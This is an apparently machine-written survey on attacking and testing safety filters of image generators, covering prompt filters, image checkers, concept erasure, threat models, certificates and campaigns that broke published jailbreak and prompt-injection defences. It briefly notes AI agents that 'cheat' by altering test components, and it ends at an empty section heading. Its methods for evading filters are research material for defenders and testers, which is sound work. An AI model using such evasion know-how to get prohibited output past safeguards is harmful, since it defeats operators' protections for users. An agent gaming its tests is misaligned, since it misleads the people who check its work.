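# Adaptive and non-adaptive adversarial attacks on the safety filters of image generators

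## How image generators are filtered and what makes an attack adaptive

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning model that produces a picture from a written description (a prompt). Companies that offer these models forbid certain kinds of pictures, such as pornography and graphic violence. They enforce these rules partly with safety filters, which block requests or pictures that they classify as breaking the rules. Prompt filters check the user's text, or the generator's internal encoding of it, before the generator produces a picture, while image checkers check the finished picture before the user sees it.

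Researchers test filters by attacking them, which means trying to get prohibited pictures past them. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned to beat the particular defence being tested. A non-adaptive attack, such as a fixed list of prompts written for another system, is not tailored to that defence. A reported success rate means little without knowing which kind of attack produced it.

### From prompt to picture

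Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, an open model that anyone can download and inspect. It is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step. A network called the text encoder first splits the user's prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds markers for the start and the end, and converts the result into numbers. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the output in version 1.4 as a table with 77 rows, one for each token position, and 768 columns. This table is the prompt's encoding, or embedding, and the rest of the generator works from it alone.

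The encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures to give matching texts and images similar encodings. Several filters use this similarity to compare a picture directly with a phrase.

Drawing starts from random noise in a compressed form of the picture. At each step a network estimates how much of what it has is noise, and the system subtracts part of that estimate. It makes the estimate twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

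noise estimate = ε(no prompt) + η × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

Here ε is the network's output and η, typically 7.5, sets how strongly the prompt influences the result. After the last step, a decoder turns the compressed form into pixels.

A prompt filter examines either the words that go into the text encoder or the numbers that come out. An image checker examines the picture after the decoder produces it. Concept erasure changes the generator, which sits between the two, so that it no longer readily draws a given kind of content. Erased Stable Diffusion and SafeGen, two methods that Qi and colleagues review, both alter the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate pieces of the input to one another. Safe Latent Diffusion has a similar aim but needs no retraining, because it pushes each denoising step away from unwanted content. None of these methods blocks a prompt or an image,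 so the user still gets a picture, ideally a harmless one. When a system combines erasure with a filter, an attack can therefore fail either because the filter blocks it or because the generator doesn't draw the unwanted content.

Some generators do not use diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes one that is part of the company's general chat model. It works autoregressively, producing the picture as a sequence in which each piece depends on those before it. This changes the middle of the pipeline, but filters can still check the prompt before generation and the picture afterward.

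### Filters on the prompt

The simplest prompt filter is a word list, which blocks any prompt that contains a forbidden term. It can block harmless prompts, such as two that Qi and colleagues collected, one about bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones" and one about a medical training exercise on gunshot wounds. It can also miss a prompt that describes a prohibited scene without using any listed word.

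Text classifiers replace the list with a model trained on labelled examples. NSFW-T, an open classifier built on the small language model DistilBERT, estimates the probability that a prompt is unsafe and flags the prompt if that probability exceeds 0.5. The OpenAI Moderation API, a hosted classifier, returns a separate score for each category of harm.

Another group of filters inspects the generator's encoding of the prompt. LatentGuard converts the encoding into a form trained for safety decisions, then measures how close it is to the encodings of known harmful concepts. GuardT2I uses a language model to turn the encoding back into ordinary sentences and checks them for harmful intent. SafeGuider, designed by Qi and colleagues, uses only the end marker's row, because they found that it captures the meaning of the whole prompt. A small three-layer network then gives that row a safety score.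 All these designs inspect the same numbers that guide the image generation, so they may catch a prompt that looks like harmless nonsense as text but would produce a prohibited image.

Hosted services have lately moved towards using general language models as moderators. In April 2026, OpenAI described the first check on a request to ChatGPT Images 2.0 as a set of safety classifiers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September, instead describes the first check as a language model that assesses the request against the company's policy. A second model, trained to reason about intent and content rules, then serves as both prompt filter and image checker. It examines all the text and images that go into the generator, and examines the output before the user sees it.

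### Checkers on the finished picture

The best-documented image checker is Stable Diffusion's. Its developers did not explain how it works, but Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked this out from the public code and described it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. The checker encodes the picture with CLIP and compares the result with 17 stored encodings of unwanted concepts, each with its own threshold. If the picture is too similar to any of them, the system replaces it with a black image. If the picture is close to one of three further "special care" concepts, the checker lowers the thresholds for the other 17, which makes the filter stricter.

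Q16, a checker that many researchers use, also compares pictures with stored encodings, but its developers tuned those encodings on labelled images. One represents morally acceptable content and the other unacceptable content, and Q16 assigns each picture to the nearer one. Other checkers classify the picture as a whole. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes one called MultiHeaded, which has separate outputs for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. NudeNet includes a detector that locates exposed parts of the body. A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, can judge an image against a written policy, so an operator can change the rules by changing the instructions.

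These designs differ in what they cover, and a prohibited picture can get through the gaps without any attack. Qu and colleagues compared eight checkers on about 10,000 hand-labelled pictures. They reported F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are higher when a checker catches more unsafe pictures and raises fewer false alarms. The average was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Checkers trained only on real-world images also did worse on generated ones.

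### Scores, thresholds and false positives

Nearly all these filters calculate a score and compare it with a threshold. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, give a general form for filters that work by similarity. If f(p) is the encoding of the prompt and f(c) that of a forbidden concept, the filter blocks the prompt when

S(f(p), f(c)) > τ for at least one concept c,

where S measures similarity and τ is the threshold. (Their printed formula has the inequality the other way round, which would suit a distance; their discussion describes the rule as it stands here.) Lowering τ catches more prohibited requests and also blocks more harmless ones. The share of harmless requests that a filter wrongly blocks is its false-positive rate.

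*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) shows how differently developers strike this balance. The study ran three prompt filters on 2,216 harmful prompts and 2,400 harmless ones in standard American English.

| Prompt filter | Harmful prompts detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 71.6% | 15.6% |
| LatentGuard | 37.3% | 3.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 30.0% | 0.2% |

The table is not a ranking of the filters. NSFW-T catches the most partly because it flags so much, and a stricter threshold would raise the other two filters' detection rates but also cause some additional false alarms. A prompt's dialect can also change a filter's error rates, even when the threshold stays the same. Kim and colleagues had a language model rewrite the same prompts in different dialects, without trying to evade the filters. Rewriting them in Chicano English raised NSFW-T's false-positive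 rate to 43.8%, and rewriting the harmful prompts in Jamaican English lowered the Moderation API's detection rate by 4.6 percentage points.

Image checkers make the same kind of mistake. In *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022), the model's checker blacked out 4,620 pictures, or 1.76% of the total, including some generated from harmless prompts such as "System Clock".

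On a large service, even a low false-positive rate blocks many harmless requests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. At that scale, a filter that wrongly blocked one harmless request in a hundred would turn away about 40 million a week. Blocking more unsafe output can also mean refusing more acceptable requests, as OpenAI (2025) found when it tested 4o image generation on thousands of adversarial conversations. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system avoided unsafe output in 95.5% of cases and accepted 94.1% of the requests it should have accepted. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well raised the first figure to 97.1% and cut the second to 85.6%. A filter may block almost every attack only because it blocks many requests of all kinds, so its attack results should be reported with its false-positive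 rate.

### What counts as getting through

An attack's bypass rate is easy to confuse with its attack success rate. The bypass rate is the share of attempts that the filter lets through, regardless of the picture produced. The attack success rate is the share that pass the filter and also produce a prohibited picture, though studies differ in the details.

The bypass rate can be much higher than the rate of unsafe pictures. OpenAI tested the larger Images 2.5 model on prompts that its staff had written to elicit prohibited pictures. About 78% of the prompts produced a picture that reached the user, but only 1.09% produced an unsafe one. In the hate category, the figures were about 88% and 0.36%. Reporting only the bypass rate would make the system look nearly defenceless, even though the generator had drawn something acceptable in most of these cases. By contrast, the system blocked 89.1%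 of the prompts for sexual content outright, and 0.52% ended in an unsafe picture.

Measuring an attack's success rate requires a person or program to judge which pictures are prohibited. This judge is often an automatic classifier with its own threshold, and judges can disagree. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) counts NudeNet detections with a confidence of at least 0.6, while *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) uses a cut-off of 0.5, so a detection at 0.55 would count only in the second study.

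### What the attacker knows

A test also needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they may use. The standard discussion comes from research on image classifiers, where attackers alter a picture slightly so that a network mislabels it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list what a defender might share or withhold: the model's architecture and weights (the numbers it has learned), the training method and data, any randomness in its operation, and the ability to query it.

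A white-box attacker can inspect the defence's internals. Athalye and colleagues assume this attacker knows everything except the random choices the system makes while running. A black-box attacker sees only the system's responses, as someone using a hosted service normally does. Black-box tests can differ in how much information they give the tester, because some responses reveal more than others. A bare refusal gives one bit of information, whereas customers of Google's Imagen generator can request rounded safety scores for both input and output, according to Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*.

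Athalye and colleagues argue that any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and query the model. They also reject artificial limits on computing power, reasoning that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. A query limit is easier to justify for a hosted image generator, because each attempt passes through the operator's servers and the operator can suspend accounts that show a pattern of misuse, as OpenAI sometimes does.

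### Four grades of test

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and "only restricted by the threat model". If designers attack their filter, find a weakness and patch it, the result is a different filter, and an adaptive attack on it must take the patch into account. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to held-out test data in machine learning, which loses its value once a developer has tuned the model to it.

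Published tests of image-generator filters fall short of this definition by varying amounts and can be divided into four grades. The weakest tests use plain requests for prohibited content, like those in Kim and colleagues' experiment. They measure whether a filter covers the content it should.

The next type of test uses transferred prompts, which an attacker has prepared on another system and the tester uses unchanged. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their own defence on collections of adversarial prompts that earlier researchers had released. Such a test can show whether a filter blocks known attacks, but because the prompts predate the filter, they could exploit a weakness specific to that filter only by luck.

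A tester can go further and re-run an existing general attack against the defended system, using the new filter's responses to guide the search for prompts. This tunes the prompts to the defence but leaves the search procedure unchanged. If the search fails, the filter may be strong, or the procedure may be unsuited to it.

In the most demanding grade, the redesigned attack, the tester studies the defence, works out what it depends on and builds an attack around that. Only a redesigned attack fully meets the 2018 definition. Re-running a general attack is adaptive in a weaker sense, because the tester has tuned something against the filter. Ordinary and transferred prompts are non-adaptive.

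The defence by Zhang and colleagues shows why the last two grades need separating. It was designed against attackers who query a filter repeatedly and use each allow-or-block decision to choose their next attempt. The system therefore avoids outright refusals and returns a picture with the harmful regions edited out. A search that relies on refusals would probably do badly against it, which would be a real achievement. But that result would not show how well an attack might do if its designer had known from the start that the system returns edited pictures.

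Some authors cause confusion by calling any attack "adaptive" if it uses the last response to adjust its next attempt. That describes how the attack searches, which can require no knowledge of how the filter works. Such an attack belongs with the re-run general attacks unless somebody has also reworked it for the defence.

An attack can also be adapted to a component other than the filter. Qi and colleagues describe prompts that look meaningless to a person but that attackers have optimised against the generator's text encoder until their encodings match prohibited content. Producing them can take white-box access and a lot of computation, but if the filter plays no part in the process, the attack is non-adaptive with respect to the filter. Prompts made without regard to the filter can be easier to detect. Qi and colleagues measured how far groups of prompts lie from harmless ones in the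 encoder's output, using a statistic that rises with the gap. The optimised prompts scored 0.993, and harmful prompts in natural language scored 0.496. A filter that uses encodings should therefore detect the optimised prompts easily, but the attackers had no reason to make them inconspicuous to a filter that did not yet exist.

A test can be weaker than its threat model. Qi and colleagues assume an adversary with full knowledge of the deployed defences, but a test meets that standard only if the attack uses the knowledge. Adaptive attacks can also become less adaptive when they are reused. OpenAI's adversarial conversations of 2025 began with human testers who were actively trying to get around the safeguards. The company then turned the conversations into a fixed set and ran its safety system on it again. Any adaptation in the conversations was to the system the testers faced, so each later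 change to the safeguards makes the set more like a collection of transferred prompts.

### Why hosted services matter most

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can decide whether to run its safety filter. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the filter is a separate program that checks the model's output, and the model works the same without it. This is why Rando and colleagues can analyse the safety filter "in" version 1.4, while Qi and colleagues choose that version for their experiments because it has no built-in safety mechanism. Concept erasure is harder to leave out because it is part of the model, although *Safety Alignment Backfires* describes suppressed content returning when someone trains the model further.

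Hosted services are where a filter's strength against a determined attacker makes a practical difference, because the filter runs on the operator's machines and every request has to pass through it. Customers get only the control the operator gives them. Google, for instance, offers Imagen customers four filtering levels and may require a review before granting access to the least restrictive.

Researchers do much of their work on open models, where they can see every component and repeat an experiment exactly. Kim and colleagues could not evaluate commercial image generators directly because the filters are proprietary. They tested the OpenAI Moderation API as a partial substitute and caution that deployed systems may behave differently.

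## What a failed attack can show: the theory and its record on other systems

An attack on a filter may fail because the filter is strong or because the attack is weak, and a reader cannot tell which from the success rate alone. Researchers working on image classifiers and language models met this problem before those studying image generators. In three campaigns between 2018 and 2025, they ran new attacks on 34 published defences whose designers had reported good results, and fully or partly defeated 32 of them.

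### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Suppose that a threat model allows a set A of attacks, and let S(a) be the attack success rate of attack a against a particular system. The system's vulnerability is the worst case:

V = the largest S(a) over all attacks a in A

Testing one attack gives one value of S(a). V cannot be smaller than that value, but it can be much larger. If the judge labels the images correctly, a measured rate of 60% shows that the vulnerability is at least 60%, but a rate of 0% doesn't rule out any level of vulnerability. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

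Averaging the results of several attacks makes the estimate worse. Suppose a tester runs two attacks on the same 100 prompts. One succeeds on 10 prompts and the other on 12, with no prompt in common. The average success rate is 11%, and the better attack's rate is 12%. But an attacker who can try both will succeed on 22 prompts. Trying both is itself an attack, so if the threat model allows the extra attempts, V is at least 22%. In general, if s(a, p) is 1 when attack a succeeds on prompt p and 0 when it does not, the figure to report for N prompts is the best attack per prompt:

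(1/N) × the sum over all prompts p of the largest s(a, p)

If the 10 prompts had all been among the 12, this figure would have been 12%. Readers can't tell which case applies from the two success rates alone, so researchers need to publish either the result for each prompt or the combined figure.

Real results can show the same effect. *Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) tested its own image checker against five attacks. For nudity, the checker missed 0%, 6%, 15%, 16% and 40% of prohibited pictures. The average is 15%, almost the same as the 14% it missed without an attack. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the attacks made no difference, although one of them nearly tripled the miss rate.

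The success rate also depends on how many queries the attacker makes. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) attacked three versions of an image generator, each modified with a different form of concept erasure to suppress sexual content. With 100 queries, the attacks never succeeded on any of the three. With 10,000 queries, the average success rates were 8%, 60% and 65%, and some runs reached 80%. The rates were still rising when the experiment ended, and the differences between repeated runs had grown.

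*SneakyPrompt* (2023) reports that none of the earlier attacks in its comparison could get past the closed commercial filter on OpenAI's DALL-E 2, but the paper's new attack could. Testing the filter with only the earlier attacks would have given a bypass rate of zero.

A failed attack is still some evidence of strength. How much depends on how often the same attack would fail against a weak filter. By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds that the filter is strong by

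P(attack fails, if the filter is strong) / P(attack fails, if the filter is weak)

If an attack fails against nine weak filters in ten, this factor is at most 1.11 and the failure should barely change anyone's estimate of the filter's strength, but the factor can be as high as 10 if the attack fails against only one in ten. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but the re-test campaigns give an idea of how often weak defences pass the tests their designers choose.

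### The attacker's problem as a search

An attacker has a target subject t in mind and looks for a prompt p. Let G(p) be the picture that the generator makes, M(G(p), t) a measure of how well the picture matches the target, and F(p) the filter's score, with higher scores for prompts that look more harmful. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise M(G(p), t), subject to F(p) < τ

where τ is the filter's threshold. For an image checker, the score depends on the picture, so the condition becomes F(G(p)) < τ. A system with several filters adds one condition for each.

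A non-adaptive attack searches for prompts that produce the target, without requiring that they pass the filter. Suppose the filter's threshold is 0.5 and the attack returns a prompt with a match of 0.95 and a filter score of 0.8. The filter blocks the prompt and the tester records a failure. Another prompt might have a match of 0.85, which is good enough for a prohibited picture, and a filter score of 0.4, which would pass. The attack didn't favor that prompt because its objective didn't reward a low filter score.

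The system is secure only if no input both passes the filter and yields a prohibited picture. Some filter designers argue that evasion and harmfulness conflict, which would make such inputs rare, but an attacker needs to find only one. A tester cannot check every prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, has room for 75 tokens between the start and end markers and a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, which allows more than 10³⁰⁰ different prompts. A failed search shows only that none of the prompts it tried both passes the filter and yields a prohibited picture.

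An attack can also fail by chance. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable picture on one try and a prohibited one on the next. If a prompt that passes the filter has a 1% chance of yielding a prohibited picture, a tester who tries it once will probably record a failure, while one who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

### What a mathematical certificate adds

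A certificate is a proof that a filter's decision stays the same for every input in some stated set. It puts an upper bound on attack success for inputs in that set, which testing with attacks cannot do. Its practical value depends on how many of the inputs available to a real attacker are in the set.

The checker by Das and colleagues comes with such a proof. Espresso encodes the finished picture with CLIP and compares it with two phrases, one for the forbidden concept and one for an acceptable counterpart, such as "violence" and "peaceful". From the two similarities it calculates a confidence g, between 0 and 1, that the picture is unacceptable, and it blocks the picture if g exceeds a threshold Γ. The confidence can change only so fast as the encoding changes. This let Das and colleagues prove that if the checker blocks a picture with encoding x, it will also block x + δ for any change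 δ that satisfies

‖δ‖ ≤ [1 − k / (k + 2(g − Γ))] × ‖x‖

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and k is a scaling constant. The proof covers larger changes when the confidence is further above the threshold, but these changes are never large. With CLIP's usual scaling (k = 100) and a threshold of one half, the proof covers changes of only up to about 1% of the encoding's length, even for a picture with a confidence of 1.

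The certified changes were smaller than 0.15, while the encodings of realistic pictures had an average length of 17. The encodings of acceptable and unacceptable pictures were at least 7 apart, more than 40 times the certified distance. Das and colleagues call their bound loose and expect the checker to be more robust in practice than it guarantees. The guarantee does rule out some possible failures. In a version of the checker without their extra training, they found that changes as small as 0.028 could potentially flip the decision.

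The proof covers attackers who edit the encoding directly, which is more than a user of a hosted service can do. But that user can write an entirely different prompt and get a picture whose encoding is far from the original's, and the certificate doesn't cover that case. It also doesn't cover pictures that the checker misses without any attack, and with ordinary prompts for disturbing content, Espresso missed 53%.

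Another method, randomised smoothing, can certify a filter without analysing its internals. The operator runs the filter on thousands of randomly corrupted copies of an input and notes the share p that it flags as unsafe. A small change to the input only slightly changes which corrupted copies are likely, so it can reduce p by only a limited amount. If the corruption is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the attacker can move a picture by a distance of at most ε, the share cannot fall below

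Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As long as this value stays above the blocking threshold, the filter will block every picture within that distance.

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the method to attackers who change text and picture together. They applied it to LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that judges text and pictures against a written policy, using cases in which the text and the picture were each harmless but the combination was not. Among the 100 cases that at least one of the compared methods could certify, the average guarantee covered about three tokens added to the end of the text. Hardly any cases were certified against five or more added tokens. If the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average fell to a third of a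 token, so most cases had no guarantee against even one replacement. Rewriting a prompt from scratch changes far more tokens than either guarantee covers. The full calculation took about 500 seconds per input on a high-end processor, and smoothing made the filter less accurate on unattacked inputs.

Mansi and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee to get wider coverage. Their certificate applies to concept erasure, not to filters. It gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the probability that the generator still draws a forbidden concept when the concept's encoding varies at random within a region around it. Across six erasure methods, the bounds were on average 16.2% higher than the success rates of standard attacks. The calculation uses two classifiers and includes their error rates. Because the certificate bounds only a probability, some individual inputs may still work even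 when the bound is low, and an attacker would look for those inputs.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can exist, given standard cryptographic assumptions. The main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to open. A model that runs long enough can open the puzzle and read a harmful request inside, while a much faster filter cannot tell the puzzle from an innocent prompt. A general proof of security for fast prompt filters is therefore impossible without assumptions about the model behind them. The theorem does not show that any existing filter can be beaten, because Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways.

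They have a similar result for filters on a model's output, but it only matters when harm is hard to recognise, because otherwise, they note, an output filter is trivial to build. People can usually recognise nudity or gore in a picture, so the theory is less of an obstacle to a good image checker than to a good prompt filter, at least in those categories.

### Nine defences that hid their gradients

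Athalye and colleagues carried out the earliest of the three campaigns in 2018. They examined the nine defences at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed without mathematical proof to protect image classifiers against white-box attackers. Their attacks stayed within the limits that each defence's designers had set on changes to a picture. The changes had to be imperceptible, often no more than 8/256 of the brightness range for each pixel.

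Attackers usually find a change that fools a classifier by following the gradient, which shows how to alter each pixel so that the classifier's error grows fastest. Seven of the nine defences disrupted this process. Some made the gradient nonexistent or wrong, some made it random, and others made it too small or too large to be useful. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients". An attack that relies on the gradient then fails, even though pictures that would fool the classifier still exist.

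After Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to hidden gradients, six of the seven defences that hid them classified between 0% and 9% of the altered pictures correctly, and the seventh classified 55% correctly. The two defences that did not hide their gradients scored 47% and 15%. The one that scored 47% was adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on attacks generated during training. Its designers had run all the checks for hidden gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend, and their claims held up in the re-test.

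These checks look for results that a properly working attack would not produce. An attacker who may change a picture more should succeed more often, and one who may change it without limit should always succeed. Random guessing should not find examples that a directed search misses. White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.

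The results for Espresso fail the last of these checks. A white-box attack that Das and colleagues had modified for use against filters scored 0% on nudity, while the search from *SneakyPrompt*, which works from a system's responses, scored 40%. Even ordinary prompts did better than the white-box attack. The original version of that attack had been highly effective against all seven concept-erasure methods in the same study, but the modified version was apparently a poor attack on filters, so we can infer little from its failure about how robust Espresso is.

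### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

The 2018 results could be read as a sign that defenders had not tested their work hard enough, and testing did improve. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no new defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. The paper tested whether these better-tested defences were robust.

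They chose thirteen defences for image classifiers from three leading conferences, each illustrating a distinct idea. They reported on every defence they had selected, so they could not have picked out the failures afterwards. For each one, they read the paper and its code, formed hypotheses about what the original tests had missed and built an attack around them. All thirteen defences were much weaker than their designers had reported. Under attack, most were no more accurate than a comparable classifier without the defence. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

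The original adaptive tests had two common faults. First, many designers reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without considering how the new defence differed. In the terms used for filters, they re-ran a general attack and mistook it for a redesigned one. Second, some attacks tried to maximise an objective that measured success so poorly that an attack could reach the best possible value and still fail to fool the classifier. A filter test can go wrong in the same way if its objective rewards low filter scores so heavily that the search drifts towards harmless pictures.

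The successful attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those the designers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues therefore trace the problem to the original tests, which they say could not support the claims made for the thirteen defences. They do not claim that the ideas behind the defences are worthless.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise for language models, where they thought testing practice had become worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. Most designers either reused fixed lists of old attacks or ran general attacks with little computing power. The researchers tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules, and prompt injections, in which somebody hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the model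 reads while working for another person.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it and gave it ample computing power. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand. They checked the successful attacks manually to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring system. The success rate was above 90% for most of the twelve defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported rates near zero.

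| Defence | How it works | Earlier result | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a secret task | Almost no missed attacks | Bypassed in every case |

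The earlier figures for the first two defences come from a fixed set of attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran themselves. The comparison is especially clear because they measured both rates on the same benchmark.

Four of the twelve defences were stand-alone filters, the type most similar to the prompt filters on image generators. Three were small text classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth was Google's proprietary Model Armor. The automated attack succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and more than 90% of the time against each of the other three filters. Many of the successful texts did not look harmful, and Nasr and colleagues concluded that the filters could not have caught them without blocking many more harmless texts. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. The researchers still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

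Tests of MELON separate the effect of searching harder from that of knowing the defence. MELON detects prompt injections by running the model a second time with a different request and comparing what it does in the two runs. An attack without knowledge of this mechanism succeeded 76% of the time, and an attack with full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time. In this case general search accounted for most of the successes, but a tester who ran only that search would have underestimated the success rate by 19 percentage points.

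On a selected group of defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them. Even a well-funded automated attack therefore gave only a lower bound on how often the defences could be broken. Nasr and colleagues say that the most a test can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that testers should try as hard as possible to break it before reporting that result.

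### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

If every defence needs its own attack, good tests will be slow and expensive. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen of the defences they tested. That is evidence against one fixed program that can test everything. It does not rule out a machine that reads about a defence, works out its weak points and writes an attack to suit, as they did.

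Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), two of whom had also worked on earlier re-tests, tested this directly in *AutoAdvExBench*. They gave AI agents the description and code of a defence for an image classifier and asked for a working attack. The benchmark has 51 defences from real research code and 24 rewritten as clean teaching exercises. In the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that the best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Progress on the real defences was quick. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of them and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30%, although the two did about equally well on the exercises.

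Agents have improved since then. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attacks that succeeded up to 80% of the time against an open OpenAI model used as a safety filter for text, compared with less than 50% for more than 30 existing methods. The paper found that the agents mostly recombined and tuned known ideas and seldom produced new ones. This may not limit them much, since Tramèr and colleagues had also needed only known techniques. *Claudini* recommends this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for testing any defence.

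*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a more ambitious goal, an automated attacker that testers can use on any target model without building a specialised one. It also identifies the risk that an agent can "cheat" by altering parts of the test that a real attacker could not touch. Such a success falls outside the threat model, so it does not count towards the lower bound.

The 2020 claim therefore still holds for fixed attack programs, but no longer for adapting an attack. This makes it harder for designers to justify a weak test by citing the cost of expert labour. A failed automated attack still doesn't prove that a defence is secure, because automation can miss weaknesses that people find, as the human competitors' lead in 2025 shows.

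### How far the lessons carry over to image generators

The lower-bound argument is purely logical, so it applies to any system. Success rates measured on one system may not hold for another, because the attacker's task changes from one system to the next.

Attackers of image classifiers usually have to keep their changes invisible, but someone typing a prompt can use any words that produce the wanted picture. This gives the attacker more freedom than in the 2018 and 2020 campaigns, so certificates that cover tiny changes offer little protection here. Automated search is also harder, because text can't be changed in small steps as pixel values can, and a new word can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable for this reason. A failed gradient attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a prompt filter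 than for an image classifier.

The generator between the user and an image checker helps protect the checker. Das and colleagues made small changes to prohibited pictures until the Espresso checker accepted them, then looked for prompts that would reproduce the altered pictures. The generator did not reproduce the changes, and the new pictures did not evade the checker. They suggest that denoising removes such fine detail. The experiment was preliminary, but it indicates that the best-known attacks on image classifiers may not work on a checker when the attacker can supply only text. This protection depends on limiting the attacker to text, and many current systems also accept pictures.

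An attack on an image generator must also get an input past the filter and produce a prohibited picture, whereas an attack on a classifier only has to fool the classifier. The extra condition could lower success rates, but it is not a reliable defence on its own. Earlier research on image classifiers showed that attackers can fool a classifier and a separate detector together, and Nasr and colleagues found the same with language models and their filters.

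The effort an attack requires is the largest difference for hosted services. The campaigns tested whether a defence could be broken, with little attention to how much effort that took. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plentiful computing power, and their attack on the stand-alone filters received each filter's confidence score after every attempt. Many hosted generators give an attacker much less feedback. According to figures that Nasr and colleagues quote, one common automated attack on language models sends the target about 256,000 queries to produce a single short text. A service that closes an account after a few dozen refusals might stop such an attack even if its filter is weak, but a tester can confirm this only by counting queries and including account suspensions in the threat model.

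## Tests on fixed collections of prompts

A common way to test a prompt filter is to run it on a list of prompts that others have published and count how many it blocks. New papers still use a few lists that researchers released between 2022 and 2024. Replaying these lists is a non-adaptive test, even when the prompts come from sophisticated attacks.

### Where the prompts came from

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced the oldest of the standard lists, Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), to measure how often Stable Diffusion drew offensive pictures. Its 4,703 prompts were written by real users and cover seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. According to *Ethical-Lens* (2024), the collectors searched for certain keywords on Lexica, a website that hosts Stable Diffusion prompts and pictures. They then used automatic classifiers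 to estimate how often each prompt produced an inappropriate picture.

Brack, Schramowski and Kersting, three of I2P's four creators, explain in *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023) that many of its prompts ask openly for prohibited content because the service they were written for did not screen prompts. They found that a list of 800 words banned by Midjourney, a hosted image generator, would have blocked 34% of I2P. From the rest, they kept the roughly 1,100 prompts that produced an inappropriate image at least half the time, which they considered good candidates for adversarial testing.

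Four other standard lists take their names from the automated attacks that produced them.

| Collection | What the attackers prepared the prompts against |
|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Generators with a safety filter |
| MMA-Diffusion | The generator's text encoder |
| Ring-A-Bell | Generators with concept erasure, without access to their internals |
| P4D | Generators with concept erasure |

*A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) lists Safe Latent Diffusion and Erased Stable Diffusion among P4D's targets. Neither method blocks prompts, so a P4D prompt can be very effective against its original target and still be easy for a text filter to detect. SneakyPrompt's prompts were designed to get past filters, but a new filter may check for something different. In both cases, replaying the prompts on a new filter is a transfer attack.

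### GuardT2I and its 2024 results

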